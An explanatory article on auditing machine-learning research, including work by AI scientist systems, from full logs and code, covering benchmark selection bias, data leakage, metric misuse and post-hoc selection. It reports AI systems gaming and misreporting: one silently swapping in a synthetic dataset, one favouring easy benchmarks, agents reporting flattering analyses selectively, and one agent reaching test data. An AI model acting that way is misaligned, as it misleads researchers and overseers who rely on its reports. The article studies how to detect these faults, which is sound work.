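# Auditing research from its full logs and code: finding benchmark selection bias, data leakage, metric misuse and post-hoc selection

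## What can a reviewer learn from logs and code that the paper does not show?

Auditing a research paper from its full record means checking what the authors reported against the study's code, the logs its programs wrote as they ran, and the saved output of every run. This is easiest in machine learning, where the whole experiment usually happens on a computer and leaves files behind. Suppose a team publishes a method for recognising plant diseases from photographs of leaves and reports an accuracy of 74%. The project's log contains 20 runs with slightly different settings and test accuracies between 65% and 74%, and the team published the highest. The 74% run is real, but readers will take 74% as the accuracy to expect on new photographs, and the best of 20 scores usually overestimates that. A reviewer who has only the paper cannot notice the problem, because the paper describes one model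 and one result.

### How researchers measure a machine-learning method

A training procedure adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers until its answers fit a collection of examples, here photographs with the correct diagnosis attached. A model can do well on those examples by memorising them, so researchers hold some data back, usually by dividing the collection into three parts. The model learns from the training set. The researchers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings, such as how long to train. They use the test set only once, after those choices are final, to estimate performance on new cases.

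That estimate is trustworthy only if nothing in the design depended on the test set. If the team looks at the test score, changes the method and looks again, the test set has become a second validation set, and the score can rise without the method improving. As a defence, Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) proposes letting analysts access the held-out data only through a differentially private algorithm, whose answers barely depend on any single example.

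A benchmark is a dataset that many groups share, with a fixed split and an agreed scoring method, so that they can compare their results. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reduces the practice to a simple rule that researchers may do anything with the training set and must rank models on the test set. He also warns that researchers may over time build models that exploit quirks of a benchmark's data. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm now rests largely on whether it beats the state of the art, meaning the best result so far, on a relevant benchmark. The score a new method has to beat is its baseline. A reader can learn little from an accuracy of 74% without knowing whether the best earlier method reached 60% or 73%.

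A metric is a formula that turns a set of right and wrong answers into one number. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of correct answers, which can be badly misleading. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a program they built to predict whether a conference accepted a paper. On papers from 2017 to 2024, the program was right 65% of the time. A rule that rejects every paper was also right 65% of the time, because the conference had rejected most of them. The two differ on the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted papers that a predictor finds with the share of its predicted acceptances that are correct. The program scored 0.62 and the rule scored 0.

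### Four faults, and why none of them proves intent

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) identifies four ways a headline number can overstate how well a method works.

Benchmark selection bias means choosing evaluation datasets because they make the method look good rather than because they suit the question. The leaf team might have had two collections, one of leaves photographed in the field among shadows and soil and one of leaves laid on white paper in a laboratory. If the paper is about helping farmers but the team tests only on the white-paper pictures because the scores are higher there, the choice is biased. Nobody can test on everything, so choosing datasets is not itself a fault. Whether the choice is biased depends on the reason for it, which authors often leave out of the paper.

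Data leakage occurs when information from the evaluation data reaches the training, tuning or design of the method. In the simplest case, the same photograph is in both the training set and the test set. More often, the leak is indirect. For example, a team building a model to detect leaf disease might take ten pictures of each leaf and shuffle all the pictures before splitting them. Pictures of the same leaf then end up in both sets, so the model can recognise the leaf instead of the disease.

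Suppose next that the stated aim is to catch infections early. The team computes both the accuracy and the share of infected leaves that the model finds, but the paper reports only the accuracy, which is high because most leaves are healthy. This is metric misuse, which means reporting a measure that makes the result look better instead of the one that fits the stated goal.

The 20 runs are an example of post-hoc selection, which means running many variants, looking at their test results and reporting only the best as if it had been the only one. Luo and colleagues compare it to p-hacking, which is trying one statistical analysis after another until something looks significant. The workshop version of *The More You Automate, the Less You See* calls it "positive result bias". Trying 20 settings is ordinary research, but the team could have picked the run with the best validation score, evaluated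 only that run on the test set and reported its score, even if it was 70%.

Leakage and post-hoc selection can overlap. Luo and colleagues see a risk of leakage wherever information from the evaluation data feeds back into building or tuning a model, and choosing among runs by test score can easily cause this. A workable distinction is that leakage changes the model or how the team arrived at it, while post-hoc selection changes only which finished result the team reports. A team that tunes on the test set and then reports its best-scoring run has done both.

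Careful people make all of these mistakes. A researcher takes the datasets that earlier papers used, or the ones that come first in a list. A student shuffles the data before splitting it because the tutorial did. Someone reports accuracy because the software prints it by default. Another researcher sees a disappointing score, finds what looks like a bug, reruns the experiment, and stops looking for bugs once the score is good, without thinking to count the earlier attempts as runs. A post on a Google policy blog calls this the "garden of the forking paths", a phrase from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. Standard significance levels don't account for the vast number of analyses that a researcher could have carried out or left out, so an honest researcher can still report a false finding.

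Attributing intent is even more doubtful when the researcher is software. In one run that Luo and colleagues examined, an AI system had replaced the dataset it was given with a synthetic one, and the reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. An audit can establish that a number is unreliable, and sometimes how unreliable it is. A charge of misconduct needs further evidence, such as a message proposing to hide the weaker runs.

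### What the full record contains

The final code, meaning the programs as they stood when the work ended, loads the data, splits them, trains the model and computes the metric, so an auditor can compare each step with the paper's account. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) includes a checklist for this comparison: every function named in a report must exist in the source, every parameter value must match the implementation, and the experimental values must agree with the raw result files. However, the final code may not show whether a script ran once or 20 times.

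Version history can show some of what the paper leaves out. Programmers commonly keep their code in a system such as Git, which stores dated versions of the files. An auditor can use these to see, for instance, that the team swapped the evaluation dataset the day after the first results came in.

The execution logs are the time-ordered output of the programs, including error messages and scores. The saved outputs include tables of results, figures, trained models and, in the best case, the model's answer to every test example. With those answers, an auditor can compute any metric, including those missing from the paper. Both the logs and the saved outputs lack anything the programmer did not tell the program to print or save.

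When an AI agent does the work, the agent trace records, step by step, the agent's messages, its tool calls (such as requests to run a program or open a file) and the responses it received. The trace often includes the agent's stated reason for a choice, written when it made the choice, which human researchers seldom record. The stated reason may not be the real cause, but it tells a reviewer more than a finished paper usually does.

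Full logs and code allow claim tracing, which means following a statement or number in the paper back to the code and output that produced it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) divides an auditor's work into three jobs: checking the code that computes a result, whether the reported result follows from that code, and the data at the start of the analysis. Success at one job does not guarantee success at the others. The audit in *ScientistOne* (2026) therefore reruns the submitted code to compare the new score with the published one, and separately has a language model compare the method section with the code. A paper can pass the rerun but fail the reading if its code reliably produces the published score using a different method from the one described. ReAgent, a tool presented in *Beyond the Text* (2026), also both reads and runs a repository.

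The table shows where evidence of each fault tends to appear. It is based largely on the detection rules that Luo and colleagues wrote for their language-model auditor. "Logs" here means the execution logs, the saved outputs and the agent trace.

| Fault | In the paper | In the code | In the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection bias | Easy or ill-fitting datasets, with little or no justification; suspiciously high scores | Loading routines for datasets that are missing from the results | The candidates on offer, any stated reason for the choice, scores on datasets that the authors dropped |
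| Data leakage | Often nothing; sometimes a score too good to believe | Test data entering training, feature extraction or tuning; a faulty split | Test scores appearing while tuning is still under way; the order in which programs opened the data |
| Metric misuse | A metric that does not match the stated goal, with no reason for it | Functions that compute further metrics | Values of metrics that the authors computed and left out; a change of metric partway through |
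| Post-hoc selection | One result, as if from one run; sometimes a test score well above the training and validation scores | A rule that ranks runs by test score, if the selection was automatic; otherwise often nothing | Every run with its scores, to set beside the one in the paper |

The signs in the paper column are weak because each has a possible innocent explanation. A very high score, for example, may come from leakage or from a very good method. The code is the natural place to look for leakage because it contains the full data split and tuning procedure. Post-hoc selection can be obvious from the list of runs even when the final code shows no trace of it. For benchmarks and metrics, the auditor also has to judge what the research question called for, which can't be settled from the files alone. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the auditor's verdicts were about as accurate as chance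 with the paper alone, but were right roughly three times in four with the logs and code.

### Why AI scientist systems make the question pressing

An AI scientist system uses language models to plan a study, write and run the code, and draft the paper with little or no human help. Lu and colleagues describe one such system, The AI Scientist, which belongs to the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It proposes ideas and discards those that too closely resemble published work. It then writes an experiment, runs it, and repairs the code if it crashes. The more independent of its two versions extends several experiments at once in a branching tree, and at the end of each stage a language model picks the most promising one as the starting point for the next stage. Finally, the system writes the manuscript. The process typically takes from several hours to a little over 15 hours.

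A system of this kind tries many variants and keeps the ones with the best scores, as human researchers do, only much faster. If those scores come from the test set, post-hoc selection happens by default, without anyone deciding to do it.

Papers from such systems have already satisfied some reviewers. With the organisers' consent, Lu and colleagues submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start. The result is modest, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference, and the team had chosen the three manuscripts from a larger number, picking the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. Other systems have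 had similar success with more human involvement. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute. Luo and colleagues note that a paper from another system, Zochi, entered the main programme of ACL 2025, a large conference on language technology. NeurIPS (2026), another leading conference, has a workshop with a separate track for papers led by AI.

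The number of papers to review is also growing. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, about one every two and a half hours, at a computing cost of roughly $1,120 each. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which analysed the first 103 papers, reports that the run began on February 12, 2026. At that rate, a reviewer who spent an evening on each paper would need more than a week to review one day's output.

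The same systems can keep a much more complete record than most human teams do. The AI Scientist stores the script for every experiment, along with the plan behind it, any error trace, the running time, the performance metrics and a judgment of whether the code was faulty. In FARS, separate agents for ideas, planning, experiments and writing pass work to one another through a shared workspace, and the system commits each task's outputs to version control as soon as the task ends. Tang and colleagues put the plans, code, logs and draft sections online with the finished papers. Since the later agents need most of these files anyway, keeping them should require little beyond storage.

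The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) calls verification the field's "central unresolved problem", partly because generated code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm. It recommends that future systems record the provenance of each experiment and a history of changes to the manuscript. Reviewers would still need to receive those records. Luo and colleagues point out that journals and conferences judge mainly the finished manuscript, and only sometimes the code.

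## How much more do auditors find when they see the logs and code?

In the last part of their study, Luo and colleagues had a language model audit the same projects twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well. It was right 51.4% of the time from the paper alone, when guessing would have given 50%, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. That gain is too large to be due to chance, but its size is less certain because some features of the experiment probably made the papers less informative than usual.

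### Two AI scientist systems and an invented puzzle

The projects came from two AI scientist systems whose code is public. One is Agent Laboratory, which the chip company AMD developed with Johns Hopkins University to do the work of a research assistant, according to Undark. It reviews the literature, plans the study, prepares the data, runs experiments, interprets the results, and writes and revises a report, in that order. The other is The AI Scientist v2, the tree-search version of Sakana AI's system, described in *THE AI SCIENTIST-v2*.

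Luo and colleagues ran both systems with their default language models, except for the model that wrote code in The AI Scientist v2. The default there was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they replaced with OpenAI's o3-mini because Anthropic had deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2025.

Both systems worked on Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, a puzzle invented for the study. Each sequence is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule decides which sequences count as positive, for example those with an even number of squares and a red fourth symbol. The AI scientist gets labelled sequences but not the rule, and has to design and train a model that classifies new sequences correctly. In several experiments, the training set had 20,000 sequences, the validation set 5,000 and the test set 10,000. Longer sequences, more kinds of symbol or more complicated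 rules make the puzzle harder.

The researchers invented a task because language models learn from public text, which includes well-known benchmarks and many published solutions to them. If an AI scientist scores highly on a famous dataset, it may have designed a good method, or the language model inside it may have memorised the data. Nobody had published solutions to this puzzle. Inventing the data also let the researchers corrupt a known share of the labels, so they knew roughly the highest score a system could legitimately reach.

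The disadvantage is that the puzzle has no practical purpose. In the leaf-disease example, a farmer's needs are a reason to prefer field photographs to laboratory ones, and an auditor can check the choice of data against them. Rows of coloured shapes give an auditor much less basis for judging the choice, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well an auditor would judge such choices in applied research.

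### 200 projects for each fault

For each of the four faults, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, 100 with the fault and 100 without it, and labelled them by hand. Data leakage and metric misuse, for example, were too rare in the systems' own output to supply 100 projects each, so the researchers inserted these faults into existing projects. For leakage, they edited the code so that the training set included the test set, then altered the logs to match so that the auditor couldn't spot the edited projects from a mismatch between logs and code.

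The auditor was a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from May 2025, and no human auditors took part. In the paper-only setting, it received the finished paper, the AI scientist's task, and a short list of rules for checking for one fault. In the other setting, it also received the code and the relevant logs. In both, it had to answer yes or no and support the answer with evidence. The researchers had refined the prompts on a small separate dataset, not on the projects the auditor later judged.

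Readers need two rates as well as accuracy to interpret the results. The true-positive rate is the share of the 100 faulty projects that the auditor flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of the 100 sound projects that it flagged. An auditor that flagged every project would score 100% on both without distinguishing faulty projects from sound ones.

| Fault | Paper alone: accuracy | Paper alone: true positives | Paper alone: false positives | With logs and code: accuracy | With logs and code: true positives | With logs and code: false positives |
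|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection bias | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Across all four faults, the auditor flagged 188 of the 400 faulty projects from the paper alone and 313 with the logs and code. Its false alarms among the 400 sound projects fell from 177 to 120. The average difference between the rates at which it flagged faulty and sound projects rose from about 3 percentage points to about 48.

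The auditor flagged almost the same number of projects for data leakage in both settings, 103 and 105. From the paper alone, it flagged sound projects slightly more often than faulty ones. With the full record, most of the projects it flagged did have leakage.

For post-hoc selection, the auditor flagged only 57 of the 200 papers when it saw only the papers, perhaps because a paper that reports one result looks like a paper about one run. With the records of all the runs, it flagged 94. The gain came from catching more faults, as it flagged 35 more faulty projects and only two more sound ones, which raised the false-positive rate from 25% to 27%.

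### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Luo and colleagues compared the two settings with Fisher's exact test. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the logs and code had no effect on accuracy. They report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four faults, even after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

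The published percentages do not support this. For benchmark selection, the auditor judged 115 of 200 projects correctly from the paper alone and 145 of 200 with the full record. Fisher's test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.002, and the same test gives about 0.001 for post-hoc selection and 7 × 10⁻⁷ for metric misuse. Only the p-value for data leakage, about 10⁻¹², is below the stated limit. A single test on all 800 verdicts in each setting would also give a p-value far below the limit, so the published figure may come from that test.

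Fisher's test is also an awkward choice here, because it treats the two settings as separate groups of projects. The table implies that the projects were the same, because a rate such as 67% or 87% is possible only if each setting included all 100 faulty ones. A paired test would count the projects on which the auditor changed its verdict, and compare how many changed for the better and for the worse. Such a test could bring all four p-values below 10⁻⁷, but only if the auditor almost never changed a right verdict to a wrong one after seeing the extra material. That is hard to believe, because the first verdicts were close to guesses. The table does not give the counts needed to check.

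The main finding still holds, because all four recomputed p-values remain below 0.01 after the Bonferroni correction. The sizes of the gains are much less precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 24 percentage points for the gain on benchmark selection, and from about 26 to 43 for the gain on leakage. These intervals also assume that the 200 projects are independent. Since the projects all came from two systems working on the same kind of puzzle, they are probably more alike than 200 papers by different research groups would be, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

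The leakage row also contains a small error, which changes nothing important. An auditor that flags 83 of 100 faulty projects and 22 of 100 sound ones is right 161 times out of 200, which is 80.5%, not 80.0%.

### Why the gain on natural faults may be smaller

Accuracy rose most for the two faults that Luo and colleagues say needed to be injected. It rose by 34.5 points for data leakage and 24.5 for metric misuse, compared with 15 for benchmark selection and 16.5 for post-hoc selection. The difference may come partly from the nature of the faults and partly from the injections.

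An injected fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Training on the whole test set is a blatant error, often visible in a line or two of code, but an auditor would have to know how the team collected the photographs to spot the leak in the leaf example. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their detection method may not work on faults that are subtler, deliberately concealed, or leave no sign in the logs.

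The injections also affect the paper-only results. The researchers describe changing a leaky project's code and logs but do not mention changing its paper. If the papers stayed the same, those with injected leakage contained no sign of it, and even a perfect auditor could have done no better than chance. A natural leak usually raises the test score, which gives a reader of the paper some reason for suspicion.

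The near-chance result for leakage is not a general limit on what an auditor can learn from a paper. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several language models examined a published study on recognising gestures for drone rescue and agreed that its evaluation did not support the claim that the method worked on people who were not in its training data. This is a single case, and human critics had already found the problem. The test included no sound papers, so it can't show how often the same models would raise a false alarm.

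The average gain of about 16 points on benchmark selection and post-hoc selection is probably a safer estimate for natural faults than the overall gain of about 23 points.

Researchers can also check whether injected faults are realistic. *Tampered ML* (2026) takes experiment designs from published papers and adds one or more flaws, such as tuning settings on the test set. Human reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and rate it as valid, ambiguous or invalid. A similar step in the detection experiment would have shown whether experts considered the injected leaks and metric changes serious and realistic.

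### Other problems with the design

Luo and colleagues credit the logs with exposing post-hoc selection and the code with exposing leakage. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot test them because the auditor never received the code without the logs or the logs without the code. Many authors already publish their code but few publish logs of every run, so a conference would want to know how much the logs add once reviewers have the code.

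The yes-or-no format probably made the paper-only auditor look worse than a sensible reviewer would. For example, one of the rules for checking leakage asks whether the researchers used the test data only once, after training had ended. A paper may contain no evidence either way, but the auditor still had to answer yes or no, so some of the 177 false alarms were presumably guesses. A human reviewer could ask the authors or say nothing.

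The prompt for post-hoc selection has a more basic problem. As printed in the appendix, it defines post-hoc selection and lists rules for finding it, but its final question is whether the paper involves data leakage. This may be a copying mistake in the appendix, in which case the results are unaffected. If the auditor received the same wording, it may have answered no for projects in which it found post-hoc selection but no leakage. Post-hoc selection does have the lowest true-positive rate of the four faults with the full record, at 67%, but this is weak evidence that the wording affected the results, because the fault may be harder to detect.

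The labels are another possible source of error. A project labelled free of one fault could still have others, since AI scientist systems sometimes replace or shrink a dataset without saying so in the paper. An auditor that noticed this and answered yes to the leakage question would have found a real problem, but its answer would count as a false positive. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports a similar problem in its own tests, where its author read every flag on supposedly clean results and datasets and found that some pointed to real defects he had introduced by accident while preparing the material.

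### Tests with stronger auditors

Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fairly modest model even in 2025, and a current one might find more in the logs, the paper or both. Several studies from 2026 use newer auditors and make similar comparisons, but none repeats the original one.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* tested GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, on short scientific programs from SciCode, a collection of research problems divided into steps. Scientists wrote numerical tests for each step, so whether a program was correct did not depend on anyone's opinion of the code. The model read each program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if any reading found a serious fault. The model flagged 87.7% of the defective programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones. It objected to some correct programs because a single step did not solve the whole research problem.

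The author then rewrote the task description to ask only about the step, and left the programs unchanged. The auditor now flagged 72.8% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. The new wording therefore cut the false-positive rate by almost 33 points, more than the logs and code did on average in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. The two studies looked for different kinds of error, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a different prompt could have noticeably changed the rates in the earlier experiment, with or without the logs and code.

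*RECLAIM* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, to audit AI agents that were trying to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. The auditor had each run's transcript and saved evidence, and was told to treat the agent's final report as unverified. It traced every reported number to the execution that had produced it and checked that the agent had used the right data split and procedure. Three people also split the 396 runs between them and graded them without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's judgments of whether an agent had reproduced a claim agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. That suggests a newer model can make good use of a full record, but the study did not test the same auditor on the final report alone. Because only one person graded each run, it also can't show how often two people would have disagreed.

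*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the original question. It describes an AI scientist system that lets a human scientist choose or edit the next hypothesis between rounds of research. At every step, the system saves the agents' conversations, the intermediate results and the report so far, and it keeps the code under version control. An audit agent can then search these files but not alter them. When the researchers inserted errors into the system's records, the audit agent found them with an F1 of 96.5%, compared with 75% for the Gemini auditor with logs and code. The newer auditor had a different set of errors to find and a record designed for searching, so its stronger model may account for only part of the difference.

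Queen and colleagues also tested two groups of human reviewers. One had the paper and code, and the other could also question an audit agent with access to the full record. The second group reported findings that matched the inserted errors at nine times the rate of the first. Counting all valid errors, the researchers put the advantage at 14 times. Both groups had the code, so code alone cannot explain the difference, which could come from the additional records, the agent's help in searching them, or both. The agent may matter a great deal, because a long project can produce millions of lines of logs and code, far more than a person could read. The researchers also developed the system, so they had an interest in a good result.

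During the research, their audit agents found a fault that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had gained access to test data while developing a model. The team used the saved record to find the round where this happened, returned to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions on the system's file and web access, and reran the affected research.

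## How can an auditor tell that benchmarks or metrics were chosen to flatter the result?

Benchmark selection bias and metric misuse both come from choices the researchers made, so an auditor can investigate them in the same way. The auditor needs to find out which options the researchers had, when they chose and what reason they gave at the time, then compare that history with the paper.

Suppose the leaf team recorded in the first week that it had chosen the field photographs because farmers will take their pictures outdoors. In the third week, it logged scores of 61% on the field photographs and 88% on the white-paper ones, and its paper includes only the 88%. The auditor can see both options, the reason for the original choice, and that the team switched after a bad result. If the team had instead rejected the field photographs before training anything, because many of the diagnoses attached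 to them were wrong, the published paper could be almost the same, but the choice would be defensible.

Developers can require an AI agent to write such notes. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) instructs its agent to mark each candidate dataset as selected, excluded or still under consideration, and to explain every decision in detail. It also instructs the agent to consider excluding datasets on which existing methods score almost perfectly.

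When nobody recorded the options, the auditor has to reconstruct them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) did this for general-purpose language models by collecting the benchmarks in five developers' release reports and keeping those that appeared in at least two reports. An auditor could do the same with recent papers on plant disease. If most of them use a dataset that the leaf team left out, the team should be able to explain why.

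### Twenty datasets under random names

Luo and colleagues gave their language-model auditor the full list of available benchmarks so that it could check whether a system had picked the easiest ones or skipped harder or more standard ones without justification.

To find out how AI scientist systems choose datasets, the researchers built 20 for their invented symbol puzzle. The datasets differed in the complexity of the hidden rule, the number of different symbols and the sequence length. Each was harder than the one before in exactly one of these respects and easier in none, so the researchers knew the order of difficulty. They grouped the datasets into five tiers, gave each dataset a random five-letter name and shuffled the list before every run. The systems saw only each dataset's name and a best-known score, which the researchers had made up and set lower for harder datasets. Each system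 had to choose four datasets and justify the choice. None of the datasets had a reputation, so a system could not prefer one for being popular.

Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four benchmarks on the list. The researchers ran it 1,000 times and stopped each run after data preparation, because a pilot study had shown that the choice didn't change later. It selected benchmarks in 945 runs and took the first four in 779 of them (82.4%). A random choice of four from 20 would match the first four about once in 4,845 runs. When the researchers removed the best-known scores from the task, the system still took the first four in 738 of 927 selections (79.6%).

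This habit did not favour easy datasets because the list was in random order. It is still a poor way to choose, and it could easily cause bias outside the experiment, where lists are seldom random. If a list begins with the oldest and easiest datasets, a system that takes the first four will get flattering scores. An auditor can check for this by comparing the datasets the agent used with the order in which its instructions listed them.

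The AI Scientist v2 behaved differently, choosing benchmarks from the easiest tier more often when it was shown the best-known scores. The researchers had it generate 1,000 research ideas with those scores and 1,000 without, and did not run the experiments. Many ideas named no benchmarks, although the task asked for them. Among the 350 ideas that named benchmarks when the scores were shown, 47.1% of the choices came from the easiest tier. Among the 308 that named benchmarks without the scores, the share was 18.0%, close to the 20% that an even spread would give.

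### Why one easy choice proves little

A chi-squared test measures how far observed counts differ from the counts expected under an assumption. If The AI Scientist v2 had no preference among the five tiers, the expected count for each would be 70, a fifth of the 350 choices. For each tier, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count.

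| Tier | Share, scores hidden | Share, scores shown | Count out of 350, scores shown | Expected count | Squared difference ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 18.0% | 47.1% | 164.9 | 70 | 128.5 |
| Moderate | 17.9% | 16.4% | 57.4 | 70 | 2.3 |
| Standard | 22.6% | 11.5% | 40.3 | 70 | 12.6 |
| Hard | 18.2% | 9.0% | 31.5 | 70 | 21.2 |
| Extreme | 23.3% | 15.9% | 55.7 | 70 | 2.9 |

The unrounded values in the last column add up to 167.6, the figure that Luo and colleagues report. With five tiers, a system with no preference would produce a total above 9.5 only about 5% of the time, and a total as high as 167.6 with probability below 10⁻³⁰. With the scores hidden, the total was 4.82, and a system with no preference would produce a total at least that high about 31% of the time.

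The published percentages can't be shares of 350 ideas, because they would give fractional counts, such as 31.5 ideas in one tier. Each idea was supposed to name four datasets, so the percentages are probably shares of all the datasets named. If so, the test is cautious because it counts each idea only once. Counting every dataset separately would have made the total about four times as large and treated four related choices as independent.

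A single paper provides much less evidence. If each tier held four datasets, a researcher who picked four of the 20 at random would include at least one from the easiest tier 62% of the time, and two or more 16% of the time. An auditor who treated every easy dataset as a sign of bias would accuse many innocent researchers. This may partly explain why the auditor in the detection experiment, even with the logs and code, raised more false alarms about benchmark selection than about any other fault.

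The skew also doesn't establish that The AI Scientist v2 was trying to make its results look good. The datasets differed only in their best-known scores, and the system was instructed to choose ones that suited the algorithm's "strengths", which is almost an instruction to select favourably. An easy dataset makes the accuracy look impressive but doesn't necessarily make the improvement look large, because a high best-known score is hard to beat. The system also could not have been dropping datasets on which its own method had failed, since no experiment had run. The written summary of a talk by Kasirzadeh (2025), *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, describes the systems in general as cherry-picking easier benchmarks, but the experiment found a preference for easy datasets in only one of the two.

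### Replaying the choice

An auditor who has only one paper from an AI system can sometimes produce the missing runs by giving the system the same task again. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical correction for data analyses that AI agents do for economists. In these analyses, the flattering choice is usually a set of variables or a population that gives a low p-value.

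After an agent has chosen an analysis and written the code for it, the researchers draw many random subsamples of the data. On each one, they run the saved code to get a p-value, then reset the agent and let it choose an analysis again. They calculate how often the agent picks the original analysis on subsamples where the p-value is at least as low as the original one, and divide that by how often it picks the same analysis across all subsamples. If these rates are 60% and 30%, the ratio, which they call the selection multiplier, is 2. By Bayes' rule, the agent's selectiveness has then doubled the chance of seeing such a low p-value when no real effect exists, so a reported p-value of 0.03 should become 0.06.

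The distortion can be large. On simulated data with no real effects, an agent that runs one analysis fixed in advance should find a significant result about 5% of the time. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked four current agents for a compelling finding in such data, the agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time. The request encouraged a search, so these rates don't apply to agents with neutral instructions. Behaviour also varied by model. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was almost twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time.

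An auditor who reads only an agent's stated intentions can be wrongly reassured. In one of their cases, GPT-6-Luna was working on data about immigration and support for welfare and explicitly tried to restrain its own search. It still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

This correction requires p-values, which many machine-learning papers don't report, but an auditor can still use the replay. In a similar test, Luo and colleagues hid the best-known scores, and the preference for easy datasets disappeared. The auditor needs the original instructions and the same language model, which its developer may have withdrawn.

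### Two metrics that can disagree

For metrics, Luo and colleagues instructed their auditor to check mainly whether the reported ones reflect the stated aims and whether the researchers computed others but published only the favourable ones.

Testing AI scientist systems for this fault required two equally reasonable metrics, because with familiar ones a system might have a good reason to prefer one over the other. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a pair for the symbol puzzle. Shape-weighted accuracy (SWA) gives more credit for correct answers on sequences with many different shapes, and colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) does the same for colours:

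SWA = (Σ shapesᵢ × correctᵢ) ÷ (Σ shapesᵢ)

CWA = (Σ coloursᵢ × correctᵢ) ÷ (Σ coloursᵢ)

Here shapesᵢ is the number of different shapes in sequence i, from 1 to 4, and coloursᵢ is the number of different colours. The value of correctᵢ is 1 if the model classified the sequence correctly and 0 if it did not, and Σ means adding up over all the sequences. The two metrics can differ widely on the same answers, as in this small example:

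| Sequence | Different shapes | Different colours | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | Correct |
| B | 3 | 2 | Correct |
| C | 2 | 3 | Wrong |
| D | 1 | 4 | Wrong |

The model is right on half the sequences, so its plain accuracy is 50%. Its SWA is (4 + 3) ÷ 10, or 70%, and its CWA is (1 + 2) ÷ 10, or 30%. A researcher could make the model look decent or poor by choosing which one of these scores to publish.

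The researchers made SWA and CWA disagree by corrupting the test labels. In one version, they flipped the labels of 30% of the test sequences that contained all four shapes, which lowered SWA more than CWA. In the other, they did the same to sequences with all four colours, which lowered CWA more. A simple baseline model scored 68.0% on SWA and 71.5% on CWA in the first version, and 66.6% and 61.6% in the second. A system could make its result look better by reporting only CWA in the first version and only SWA in the second.

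Luo and colleagues also varied which metric came first in the instructions, and ran each combination ten times. The table gives the number of runs. The "neither" column is the remainder after the three outcomes they list.

| System | Listed first | Metric that the noise lowers more | SWA only | CWA only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | SWA | SWA | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
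| Agent Laboratory | SWA | CWA | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | CWA | SWA | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | CWA | CWA | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | SWA | SWA | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | SWA | CWA | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | CWA | SWA | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | CWA | CWA | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depended far more on the order of the metrics than on the results. When SWA came first, the system used only SWA in all 20 runs, whether it made the result look better or worse. SWA made the result look better in ten of those runs, and an auditor who had only those ten papers could reasonably suspect misuse. The agent trace removes that suspicion because it shows that the system chose SWA while planning, before it had any results.

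The three runs in the fourth row fit the pattern of selective reporting better. The system had both metrics, CWA came first in its instructions, and it published only the higher one. But chance could easily produce a difference of three runs in ten against none in the row above (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.21). Ten runs per combination are too few to rule out a modest tendency to flatter, and a gap of 3.5 to 5 points may have given the system little reason to report selectively.

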